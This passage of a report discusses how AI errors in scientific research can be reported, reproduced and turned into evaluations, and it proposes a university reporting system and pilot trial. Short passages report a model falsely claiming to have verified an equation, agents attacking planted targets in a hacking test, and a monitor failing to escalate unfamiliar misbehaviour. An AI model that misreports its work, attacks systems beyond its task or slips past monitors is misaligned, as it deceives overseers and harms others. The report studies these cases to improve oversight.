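An evaluation is a repeatable test of a model's behaviour on a fixed set of tasks. To build one from the dilution error, the developer would first need the exact prompt, the earlier conversation, the model version, the settings and any tools the assistant used. Users can supply much of this. In *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer listed the model, its reasoning levels, the device and the browser version. The customer also saw the failures in new conversations, and some of them in a second browser, so a single faulty conversation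 or browser is less likely to be the cause.

Other details are invisible to users. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the scaffolding (the code that passes text between the model, its tools and the user). They recommend that companies that build and deploy agents keep such records and give investigators access on request.

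The developer would then try to reproduce the error. If one answer in 20 is wrong, as supposed earlier, the developer would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. The model may also have been withdrawn by then. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Thinking in March 2026, it kept the old model available to paying ChatGPT users for only three months. An error that the current model no longer makes is still worth testing for, because a later model could make it again.

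Sometimes the user's tools cause the error. Ezell and colleagues give the examples of a coding environment with outdated libraries and an agent that can't see all the error messages its code produces. Suppose the student's assistant had looked up her stock in the laboratory's inventory, which wrongly listed it as 1 millimolar instead of 10. Ten microlitres would then have been the correct volume for the listed concentration. The developer could find this out by rerunning the request with the saved inventory entry and again with a corrected one. If the correction removed the error, the laboratory would need to fix its inventory, and retraining the model wouldn't help.

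Next, an expert has to establish the right answer. Any cell biologist could do this for a dilution in a minute or two. For a statistical analysis, two experts might defend different methods, in which case the evaluation should accept both or leave the case out.

The expert should also check how the developer grades the answers. On one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 got a lower score for hateful content partly because the grader penalised translations that OpenAI's policies allow. Removing private details can also create false errors. OpenAI suspects that its process for doing so made GPT-5.5 appear to fabricate more facts than it did. This could happen if the software replaced a real name in the user's question but the model answered with facts about the real person.

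A single question is easy to memorise, so the developer needs variants. These would suit the dilution error:

| Stock | Target | Final volume | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 millimolar | 10 micromolar | 1 ml | 1 microlitre (the original question) |
| 10 millimolar | 100 micromolar | 1 ml | 10 microlitres |
| 5 millimolar | 10 micromolar | 2 ml | 4 microlitres |
| 10 millimolar | 10 micromolar | 0.1 ml | 0.1 microlitres, too little to pipette reliably, so dilute the stock first |
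| 2 mg/ml, drug not named | 10 micromolar | 1 ml | Ask for the drug's molecular weight |

"Ten microlitres" was the wrong answer for the student but is the right one in the second row, so a model can't pass by learning to avoid it. The last two rows test whether the model notices a practical problem or a missing fact, and these are the cases where a working scientist's advice is most useful to the developer.

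The developer should keep some variants out of training. If scores rise on the variants used in training but not on the hidden ones, the model has memorised answers instead of learning to do dilutions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) states that two of its security tests came from the same data as the training examples, so the scores could not show how the model would handle new attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built some tests only after training had finished. The model could not have seen those tests in training, but the next model might, because OpenAI could use them to train it.

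Finally, the developer has to run the evaluation on every later version and rerun older models whenever the grading changes, or the scores won't be comparable. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's published scores on its health tests because it had set up the tests incorrectly.

OpenAI has taken a security incident through most of these steps. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it built a test from some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark involved in the incident. It planted an easier target, which a well-behaved model should leave alone, in the surrounding test software. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had penalised cheating on other tasks during training but had not built training exercises to match this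 test. The result is therefore better evidence of general improvement than a replay of the original incident would be, although the test covered only two planted services.

### Four uses for reports

Reports are most useful for finding new kinds of failure, because one good report can be enough. A chemist can recognise a dangerous instruction even if nobody at the developer thought to describe that kind of error. Automated monitors are weaker at this, as an experiment in the GPT-5.5 card shows. OpenAI uses an AI monitor to rate misbehaviour by its internal coding agents from 0 to 4, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. Researchers took cases rated 3 and removed the description of that type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of those cases at least 2, but fewer than half at 3. Most of the serious cases of an unfamiliar kind might therefore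 never have reached a human reviewer. OpenAI was working on ways to pass unusual low-rated cases to people.

Building evaluations is the next best use of reported errors. It takes far more work per report, but the reports don't have to be representative, because the evaluation tests whether a model can handle a known difficulty. A few dozen confirmed errors from different fields could make a useful test.

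Reports can also suggest better warnings and interfaces. If several of them described users trusting neat but wrong calculations, the developer could make the assistant show the units at every step or do the arithmetic in code. Developers can change a model's instructions within hours, as OpenAI did during the flattery episode, but such changes can have side effects. One of the three changes behind the 2026 complaints was an instruction to make Claude less wordy, which made its coding worse in combination with other changes to its instructions. A warning on every calculation would probably lose its effect within days. Before adopting a new warning, a developer should plant errors in test sessions and measure whether the warning helps users catch more of them.

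Reports are least useful for estimating a model's error rate. Journalists and university purchasing departments may still be tempted to use them this way, since a count of reports looks like a score.

### Why report counts can't rank two models

Suppose two models have the following record over a month of scientific use. The numbers are invented, and users of both models catch half of the consequential errors:

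| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted tasks | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Rate of consequential errors | 1% | 3% |
| Consequential errors | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Errors caught | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Reporting rate | 8% | 2% |
| Reports | 400 | 30 |
| Reports per 100,000 tasks | 40 | 30 |

Model A receives 13 times as many reports as Model B, although Model B is three times as likely to make an error on any task. Dividing reports by the number of tasks corrects for A's larger user base, but A still looks worse because its users report four times as large a share of the errors they catch. That could happen because A's developer put a reporting button next to every answer. Ranking the models by reports would then penalise the developer for making reporting easy.

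A random sample of tasks avoids this problem. An independent group could draw 1,000 tasks at random from real scientific use, have both models do each one, and ask experts to check the answers without knowing which model wrote them. With the rates in the table, the experts should find about ten errors by Model A and 30 by Model B. The 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 0.5% to 1.8% for A and 2.1% to 4.3% for B, so B would clearly be worse. With only 100 tasks, they would find about one error by A and three by B, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

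Both models need to be given the same tasks because scientists may save their hardest problems for one of them. The experts would count some wrong answers that a user would have thrown out at once, and they would miss some subtle errors. Neither problem should change the ranking much unless one model's errors are harder to spot than the other's.

The main drawback is the expert time required. At 20 minutes each, checking 2,000 answers would keep one expert busy full time for about four months. OpenAI has a less labour-intensive method. It takes a representative sample of past conversations with identifying details removed, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and uses software to label the results. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI checked this method by using it to estimate known rates of misbehaviour in GPT-5.5, and the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. With that accuracy, the method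 could probably distinguish a 1% error rate from a 3% one, but not from a 1.3% one. The check covered behaviour such as misrepresenting completed work, and software may be worse at recognising a faulty dilution.

### Signals that nobody has to send

Developers can learn about some errors without waiting for reports, because users react to bad answers in ways that appear in the logs. All of these signals are ambiguous:

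| What the log shows | It may mean | It may also mean |
|---|---|---|
| The user rewrites the answer | The user corrected an error | The user wanted a different style |
| The user restores an earlier version of a file | The AI broke something | The user changed plans |
| The user writes "that's wrong" | The answer was wrong | The user was wrong |
| The user copies the answer and leaves | The answer was right | Nobody noticed the error, or someone caught it later |

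The dilution error belongs in the last row. The student would seem satisfied to the developer, who could learn of the error only from a report.

Logs do have two advantages over reports. They cover everyone who uses the product, so a change in people's willingness to report can't explain a jump in restored files after an update. They can also contain evidence that users never see, such as the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which OpenAI's monitor reads. In one case from the company's internal use, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. When challenged, the model found that its script had simply been given the expected result. The challenge exposed the false claim, but the monitor's record also shows that the model knew the claim was false when it made it, which a user's report would probably have left out.

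Monitoring still misses many incidents. In the cloud study cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people reported 38.3% of incidents. Monitors can also produce more alerts than staff can check. A developer could use changes in the logs to decide where to look and then rely on written reports to learn what went wrong.

### Confidential research

A scientist may reasonably refuse to show the developer a patient's data or a company's compound, even if she can choose who gets her report, as with FLARE-AI. But the developer still needs enough detail to reproduce the error.

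A researcher can often share the question that produced an error without the confidential part. A question about diluting a drug works as well with "drug X" in place of the real name, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on the drug. For a faulty analysis script, she could make up a small data set with the same structure. She should then check that the rewritten question still produces the error, because rewording can make it disappear. This takes time, and it won't work if the error depends on the secret itself, such as a wrong prediction about a new molecule. Removing names may also not be enough to protect people's identities. Sidhu and colleagues point to research on attacks that identify people in supposedly anonymous data.

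A student who uses her university's account may need the university's permission to send the conversation. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* does not apply to data that the company processes for commercial customers, because the customer controls that data. Universities could settle the question of permission in advance in their contracts.

Developers can also share what they learn without exposing conversations. Anthropic has let outside researchers study how people use Claude through a system that shows them descriptions of groups of conversations and the number in each, but never the conversations themselves. A university could use a similar system to find out whether dilution errors were common, but it could not reproduce an error from the counts. The system also would not reassure a scientist who is worried that the developer has her conversation at all.

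### Ignored reports and unpaid work

Scientists may also doubt that developers will act on their reports. Fortune (2026) criticised Anthropic's slow response to complaints about Claude Code, and users could not always tell whether a fix had worked. InfoQ (2026) describes Reddit users who said that an instruction to be less wordy remained after Anthropic announced its removal. One of them wrote a script to counteract the instruction and found that it improved the output. This is weak evidence, because the same person wrote the script and judged the results, but Anthropic could have settled the matter by publishing the current instructions.

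A laboratory's best protection against being ignored by the developer is to send a copy of its report to an independent group. If that group holds 30 reports of the same error, it can publish the pattern, as Laurenzo did with her logs, and other laboratories can protect themselves while they wait for the developer to act. The reporting laboratory can also improve its own checks without the developer's help.

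Another objection is that a developer might train its model on the reported questions and announce that it had fixed the problem. The training would help the next student who asks the same question get the right answer, but presenting the result as a general improvement would be harmful. Outsiders can test that claim with variants of the questions that the developer has never seen. They would need an agreement that stops the developer from keeping the variants, because any question sent to a company's servers could otherwise end up in its training data.

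The complaint about free labour is harder to answer. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $30 billion by April 2026, according to Fortune, and a scientist who documents an error, works out the right answer and writes variants is doing skilled work for a company like that. If the company fixes the error, she gets a better tool, but so do its other customers, and the company gets most of the money. Under a fair arrangement, scientists would spend only a few unpaid minutes describing an error, and developers would pay experts to do the rest, as the ERROR programme pays its reviewers. Developers could also pay into a common fund, so that no expert's fee depended on pleasing one company.

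Publishing the resulting evaluations would let universities and competing developers use them too. But once the questions are public, any developer can train on them, either deliberately or by accident when collecting text from the web. The group holding the evaluations would therefore have to publish some variants of the questions as examples, keep the rest private, and replace the private ones as they leak.

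## A reporting system for AI-assisted research

Before researchers can send anyone useful reports, somebody has to decide who receives them, which errors count and what happens next. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied how nine American industries have settled such questions. They describe a reporting system by seven dimensions: its policy goal (learning or accountability), who reports to whom, the type of event (safety, rights or security), the level of risk (from a hazard through a near miss to actual harm), whether reporting is voluntary, who knows the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does afterwards. Seven of the systems described earlier compare like this:

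| System | Goal | Who reports to whom | Type of event | Level of risk | Enforcement | Anonymity | Action afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS, US aviation | Learning | Aviation staff to NASA | Safety | Hazards and events short of accidents | Voluntary | Confidential, then anonymous | Alerts, public database |
| LFPSE, English NHS | Learning | Staff, patients and public to NHS England | Safety | Hazards to harm | Mostly voluntary for staff | Employer often knows | Local investigation, national statistics |
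| SHOT, UK transfusion | Learning | Hospitals to SHOT | Safety | Near misses and harm | Voluntary in law | Confidential | Annual report and advice |
| RO-ILS, US radiotherapy | Learning | Clinic staff, through their department, to Clarity | Safety | Hazards to harm | Voluntary | Can be anonymous | Local fix, case studies |
| LINC, Canadian laboratories | Both | Licensed facilities to the public health agency | Safety | Mostly exposures | Mandatory | Facility is known | Follow-up report, bulletins, inspections |
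| Berlin neuroscience log | Learning | Department members to a quality team | Research errors | Near misses and harm | Voluntary | Anonymous | Discussion, preventive step |
| FLARE-AI | Learning | Anyone to developers and databases | All three | Hazards to harm | Voluntary | Optional | Recipient decides |

All seven systems accept reports of events that did no harm, and six exist to help people learn. Canada's system also enforces the law. Wei and Heim find that few systems pursue both learning and enforcement, for the same reason that the FAA handed its reports to NASA. The framework's three types of event don't cover false findings, so a research system has to add a fourth for damage to the scientific record.

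The systems differ most in how they handle names. NASA collects names and later deletes them, which rules out replies, while the Berlin log collects none, which makes follow-up questions difficult. The systems also differ in whether reports go through the employer. A pilot can write directly to NASA, whereas a radiotherapist's report goes through the department where the error happened.

People who propose reporting systems for AI often skip these questions. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) examined 30 articles on AI incident reporting and found that only three covered all seven dimensions. Twenty-one didn't discuss anonymity and 14 didn't explain what would happen after someone filed a report, though a nervous student would want to know about both before filing.

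The proposed design makes the following choices. "Evidence" means a study has compared results with and without the feature. "Analogy" means another field uses the feature but nobody has isolated its effect. The remaining choices are guesses.

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Report errors that entered the work | Analogy: transfusion services don't file a report on every rejected sample |
| Report four grave kinds of error even if rejected at once | Guess |
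| Use a host outside the university and the developer | Analogy: aviation |
| Protect honest error and exclude fabrication | Analogy: aviation |
| Let reporters bypass their supervisor | Evidence for a package that included this, not for this feature alone |
| Credit groups and don't pay per report | Guess |
| Require only five answers | Evidence for the same package, but the number five is a guess |
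| Fill in technical details automatically | Analogy: a psychology laboratory's session records |
| Use broad categories and let analysts code the causes | Evidence that coders agree more on broad categories |
| Record which check worked | Analogy: transfusion |
| Rate severity at the next irreversible step | Guess |
| Reply personally within a week | Evidence from one controlled study of physicians |
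| Publish the developer's reply or its silence | Guess |
| Limit full investigations to what staff can handle | Analogy: overloaded hospital systems |

### Which errors to report

Researchers would report near misses. An error counts as having entered the work once a person or an agent saves it in a file, protocol, data set or instrument setting that a later step relies on.

The definition depends on a saved copy because people exploit vague thresholds. Wei and Heim describe how some US states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches. Companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. Researchers could similarly avoid reporting by saying "I rejected it at once", since nobody else knows how long they believed an answer, but others can check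 whether they saved a file.

Four kinds of error are serious enough to report even if the researcher rejected them immediately:

- bench instructions that could have caused serious injury, a fire or the release of a pathogen
- a wrong dose or eligibility rule for a patient or trial participant
- an agent's attempt to delete, alter or send out data without permission
- made-up data that an agent presented as measurements

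An experienced chemist may dismiss a dangerous instruction that a first-year student would follow. Analysts would still code instructions the chemist dismissed as rejected outputs, so that they don't inflate the count of near misses.

The same form would accept both lucky escapes and incidents, because the reporter may not know which has happened. A group that keeps catching an error it has already reported could press a "same again" button instead of writing another account. Software could count some of the other rejected outputs.

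### Who receives the reports

A non-profit organisation that several universities own jointly should host the reporting system. A safety office inspects laboratories, an integrity office punishes misconduct, and a funder can end a grant, so none of them can credibly promise that a report will have no consequences. An AI developer benefits if its model appears to make few errors. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, also recommend an independent recipient, and want it to use standard categories. They found that voluntary reporting in American health care had left gaps and produced data that nobody could compare.

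Clinical AI already has a host of this kind. ECRI, an American patient safety non-profit, accepts reports of suspected AI errors, including those caught before reaching a patient. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* describes ECRI's survey of 124 people responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Nearly a third had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported an AI error that reached or affected a patient. The survey shows that there are errors to report, but ECRI's channel is too new to show whether clinicians will use it.

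An independent reporting system is at a disadvantage because people tend to complain to whoever is nearest. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency only 10%. The reporting button should therefore sit inside the AI tools and electronic notebooks that researchers already use, even though the report goes elsewhere.

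Universities also have to join. Only 23 of 800 American railroads took part in the rail version of NASA's system, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A group of perhaps five universities should sign a common agreement before the research system launches, since it would be unwise to rely on universities signing up one by one afterwards. The governing board should include students and postdocs as well as professors.

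### Protection for honest mistakes

The agreement would bar a university from using a report, or anything it learned only from the report, to discipline the reporter or anyone else involved. It could still act on evidence from other sources. Protection would cover carelessness, such as running an untested script, because few people would report it otherwise.

The system should also cover the use of AI tools that the university hasn't approved. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) sets out a process for reviewing clinical AI failures and treats unapproved tools as a problem of governance and workflow. If reporting such use led to discipline, researchers would report it less, and the university would learn least about the tools it had never tested.

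The protection would not cover fabrication, falsification, plagiarism, crimes, or hiding an error after discovering it. The host would have to pass on any report of immediate danger. Reporters should see these exceptions before they start writing.

Protection would begin on the day a report was filed. Unlike the pilots' waiver, it would continue if harm came to light later, as long as the reporter promptly corrected the record.

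The agreement couldn't stop a court from demanding a report. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law protected reports from disclosure in lawsuits. Doctors probably have more reason to fear lawsuits than cell biologists do, and people don't always do what they say in a survey. Even so, the host should keep as little information as possible. It could delete contact details after closing a case, and say on the form that it can't offer legal privilege.

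### Supervisors and credit

Anyone who saw the catch could file a report without a supervisor's approval. The host would give each reporter a case number and a private code for reading replies and answering questions, so analysts could follow up without knowing the reporter's name. This would resolve most of the conflict between NASA's method and Berlin's.

In a group of six, the supervisor may still guess who wrote a report. Reporters could therefore ask the host not to contact their group, or to hold back the lesson until a chosen date, such as the end of a contract. Other groups would learn of the error later, but without these options the reporter might not report it at all. Wei and Heim note that some people fear exposure even in anonymous systems, so these options will not persuade everyone to report.

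Groups would earn credit for acting on lessons, for example by adding a check and showing that it works. Departments could count this in annual reviews, as they count training. Crediting the number of reports would have the same fault as paying for each one. With credit for action, the host also wouldn't have to reveal which groups filed reports. Groups may treat this as paperwork and add checks that nobody uses, so someone should test a sample of the checks.

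### A form with five required answers

Mui and colleagues have clinicians describe what happened and investigators add technical details, such as the model version and audit logs, if they can get them. A review can go ahead without those details. This division of work suits research well, but the clinicians' part has 12 fields, including supporting literature, which is too much for someone halfway through an experiment.

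A researcher would have to answer only five questions on the form: what the AI system produced, what would have been right, what the task was, how far the error got, and what stopped it. The first two need a sentence each, and "not sure" is an acceptable answer to the second. Typing those two sentences, about 40 words in total, takes about a minute, and choosing the other three answers from menus takes perhaps another 30 seconds. Opening and sending the form should bring the total to just under two minutes, though only a test with real users can confirm that.

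Software would fill in the time, model, version, product and settings, and the reporter could delete any of them. Few people know these details, and an expert quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* said that many clinical settings have no consistent way to link a safety event to a particular AI system. A university could fill them in automatically most easily for tools it provides. For a chatbot on someone's phone, these details would often remain "unknown".

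The menus and the analysts' codes use these categories:

| Category | Options |
|---|---|
| Task | Literature; calculation; code; data analysis; experimental protocol; instrument control; writing; other |
| Kind of error | Invented source or data; wrong value; unsuitable method; selective evidence; omission; false account of work done; unauthorised action; fault in the request or source data; other or unclear |
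| Stage reached | Rejected at once (grave errors only); private draft; shared file; experiment or analysis under way; sent outside the group; published |
| Successful check | Software; the reporter; a colleague; an experiment; an outside reader; none. Each is also planned or unplanned |
| Potential severity | 1, minor: less than a day's work lost. 2, moderate: more than a day's work or replaceable materials. 3, serious: animals, irreplaceable samples or a false claim sent outside the group. 4, grave: injury, harm to a patient or exposure of confidential data |

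The form includes "unsuitable method" and "selective evidence" because of agents that run whole projects. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes separate experiments designed to detect four failures in such systems: choosing inappropriate benchmarks, leaking test data, misusing metrics, and picking results after seeing them. Leaked data and misused metrics would count as unsuitable methods, while convenient benchmarks and hand-picked results would count as selective evidence. All four failures can occur without any false statement, so a form that covered only factual errors would miss them.

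The split between planned and unplanned checks comes from transfusion medicine, and Apolitical's *Learning before harm* makes the same distinction for government work.

Analysts would rate severity by the harm likely at the next irreversible step, and record separately how many planned checks remained before it.

The dilution error would produce this record:

| Field | Filled in by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
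| What the AI system produced | Reporter, required | "Add 10 microlitres of stock per millilitre" |
| What would have been right | Reporter, required | 1 microlitre |
| Task | Reporter, required | Calculation |
| Stage reached | Reporter, required | Shared file (the next day's protocol) |
| What stopped the error | Reporter, required | A colleague, unplanned |
| Checks that missed it | Reporter, optional | The student's read-through |
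| What would have happened next | Reporter, optional | The colleague would have treated the cells that morning |
| Conversation | Reporter, optional | Attached, with the drug's name replaced by "drug X" |
| Who may see the report | Reporter, optional | Host and developer; do not contact the group |
| Contact details | Reporter, optional | None; case number only |
| Time, model, version, product, settings | Software | Copied from the session |
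| Kind of error | Analyst | Wrong value, ten times too high |
| Potential severity | Analyst | 2, moderate: plates and some days' work |
| Planned checks remaining | Analyst | None |
| Contributing causes | Analyst | Tidy layout; plausible volume; no independent calculation |
| Local fix | Analyst and group | Second calculation before anyone prepares a plate |
| Scientific record at risk | Analyst | Yes, but only if the group had later published the result |

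The severity rating covers only the plates because treating the cells is the next irreversible step. The reporter has asked the host not to contact her group, so the group would receive the local fix in a lesson sent to everyone.

Two analysts should code a sample of reports independently. Mui and colleagues report perfect agreement on 20 classifications, but these came from five illustrative cases, and the two raters have the same initials as two of the paper's authors. Analysts who didn't design the categories and are working from hurried reports will agree less often.

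### When reporters hear back

| When | What happens | Who hears |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Automatic acknowledgement with a case number | Reporter |
| Within 5 working days, or 1 for a grave error | Personal reply from an analyst, with a question or a suggested fix | Reporter |
| Within 30 days | Local fix with a named owner and a date, if the reporter agrees | Research group |
| Every month | Shared lessons without identifying details | All participating groups |
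| Within 45 days, or 2 for a grave error | De-identified packet with the prompt, both answers, the model version and the time | Developer |
| 90 days after the packet | The developer's reply, or a note that none came | Public |

The personal reply matters most. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, a commentary on hospital reporting, describes staff who became frustrated and disillusioned when nobody told them what had come of their reports. But nobody knows what form of reply works best. Hutchinson, Sales and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation of an audit with feedback knowledge translation intervention*, planned a study of feedback on medication errors because evidence was lacking on which parts of feedback are most effective.

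The developer's packet can be released only after an expert confirms the right answer and the reporter agrees. It would give the developer enough information to start building an evaluation. The host can put pressure on a developer only by publishing that it missed a deadline, and the developer may reply without committing to anything. But even a noncommittal reply lets users see which errors the developer knows about.

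### How much work it would create

The reporting formula gives an estimate for a university with 5,000 researchers. Every input in this table is an assumption:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers using AI for consequential work | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Such tasks per person each year | 100 | 230 | 500 |
| Total tasks | 200,000 | 690,000 | 2,250,000 |
| Rate of consequential errors | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
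| Catch rate | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Errors caught | 700 | 4,830 | 31,500 |
| Reporting rate | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Reports per year | 21 | 483 | 9,450 |
| Analyst hours, at 1.5 per report | 32 | 725 | 14,175 |

If an analyst works 1,600 hours a year, the central case needs a little under half an analyst's time and the high case needs almost nine analysts. This range is too wide for a precise budget. As a rough comparison, 5,000 people would file 600 to 1,200 reports a year at the Berlin department's rate, although that department's log covers errors of every kind.

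The total also depends on how long each report takes to handle. At Berlin's 40 minutes each, the 483 reports in the central case would take 322 hours a year. At four hours each, which might be realistic if analysts often had to consult a specialist, they would take 1,932. If researchers spent two minutes submitting each report, that would add only 16 hours a year across the whole university, so nearly all the time would go into responding to reports.

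A successful system could also draw more reports than its staff can handle. *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors* describes a reporting tool for emergency departments that came with monthly reviews and anonymous case presentations. Reports rose from 81 in 2009 to 561 in 2012, or from 0.07% to 0.44% of visits. The study had no control group, but a university should be ready for similar growth, to about 2,900 reports, or six times the central estimate.

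One full-time analyst could handle that many reports only by spending more time on some than on others. Suppose lessons, second coding and dealing with developers take 300 hours a year, leaving 1,300. Spending ten minutes reading each of the 2,900 reports would take 483 hours. The remaining 817 hours would be enough to follow up fully on about 545 reports, or one in five. These should be the reports with the highest potential severity, those describing the most unfamiliar errors, and those where catching the error depended on luck. The other reporters would still get a short personal reply.

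The same rationing happens even without an explicit rule. Managers interviewed for *Acting between guidelines and reality* wanted to answer every report in their hospital units, but had so many that they left "minor" incidents unattended. In the high case, even ten minutes per report would exceed one analyst's time, so the host would have to hire more people or let software do the first reading.

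Software can probably handle the simpler codes. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026), two researchers judged whether each of 100 AI incidents had happened at work, and agreed with a kappa of 0.79. GPT-5 agreed with their final answers with a kappa of 0.66, which rose to 0.85 after the researchers revised the instructions to remove its main mistakes. However, they tested the revised instructions on the same 100 incidents, so 0.85 is probably too high. Rating potential severity is also harder than answering yes or no. Software could suggest which task each report involves and group similar reports, while people decide on severity and causes.

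### A pilot that could fail

A pilot judged by the number of reports would almost certainly succeed, because a new button and a few reminders usually bring some in. That count isn't enough, because people can use a reporting system without it measurably improving outcomes. *Can patient involvement improve patient safety?* describes a trial on 33 British hospital wards in which patients reported safety concerns and staff met to plan improvements. Every ward stayed in the trial and 86% of patients took part, yet the researchers found no significant effect on any outcome after six or twelve months.

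The pilot should mainly test whether feedback raises the catch rate. All participating groups would get the form, the protection and an automatic acknowledgement. A random half would also get personal replies, help with local fixes and the monthly lessons. The other half would get these after the trial, but all groups would receive warnings about grave errors immediately.

Groups on the same corridor may share lessons, which would blur the comparison. *Implementation of an in situ simulation-based training adapted from Morbidity and Mortality*, a protocol for a hospital trial, reduces this risk by choosing wards of the same specialty from different hospitals. Five universities could do something similar if each contributed one group from each of 22 departments, for a total of 110 groups.

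Measuring the catch rate is the hard part. If 1% of tasks contain a consequential error, auditors would have to examine 110,000 tasks to find 550 real errors in each half of the trial. At 20 minutes per task, that would take one person about 23 years. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend putting controlled faults into realistic workflows to see whether anyone detects them, which takes far less work.

In the final months of a one-year trial, the university's AI service would give each group ten answers, each with one known error. Groups would agree to this in advance but wouldn't know when the errors would appear. Auditors would choose references, calculations and plots that nobody needed within a day, and never anything meant for a patient or an instrument. The service would reveal each error after 24 hours, or sooner if someone tried to use or send the file. People who expect planted errors will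 probably check more carefully than usual, but this should affect both halves of the trial.

The trial is just large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 80%. This would require about 290 planted errors in each half if every result were independent. Because results from the same group will resemble each other, a modest correlation of 0.1 would raise the requirement to about 550 in each half, or ten errors for each of 55 groups.

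Auditors should also examine a random sample of 2,000 real tasks, comparing the AI logs with the finished files. If they found 20 real errors and groups had caught 14 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate for real errors would run from about 48% to 86%. That interval is too wide to compare the two halves, but it could show that the planted errors were much easier to spot than real ones.

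The number of reports would serve only to track the workload. Besides the catch rate, the trial should measure:

- how often a reported kind of error recurs in the same group
- how many unplanned catches lead to a planned check that is still in use six months later
- how much time researchers spend checking AI output

The last measure matters because people could raise their catch rate by checking everything twice, and might then lose more time to checking than they would have lost to the errors.

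Before the trial starts, the universities should state publicly which results would make them stop. If the observed gain is two percentage points or less, which would rule out an improvement of ten points, they should drop or redesign the costly feedback. If fewer than one in ten fully investigated reports lead to a change, they should close the system even if researchers like it. If even one person is disciplined because of a protected report, the universities should halt the trial until they have dealt with the breach.

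The pilot might produce a disappointing result only because nobody read the feedback. *Engagement is a necessary condition to test audit and feedback design features* reports a Canadian trial of feedback to physicians in long-term care that reached the conclusion in the title. The pilot should therefore record which groups open their replies and lessons. The main comparison must still include every group, because those that read their feedback may already be more careful.

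This trial can't show whether a reporting system is better than none, since both halves can file reports. Testing that would take a third set of about 55 groups with no form. The universities should add it if they can afford to, because a well-designed form may achieve no more than an occasional conversation at a laboratory meeting.
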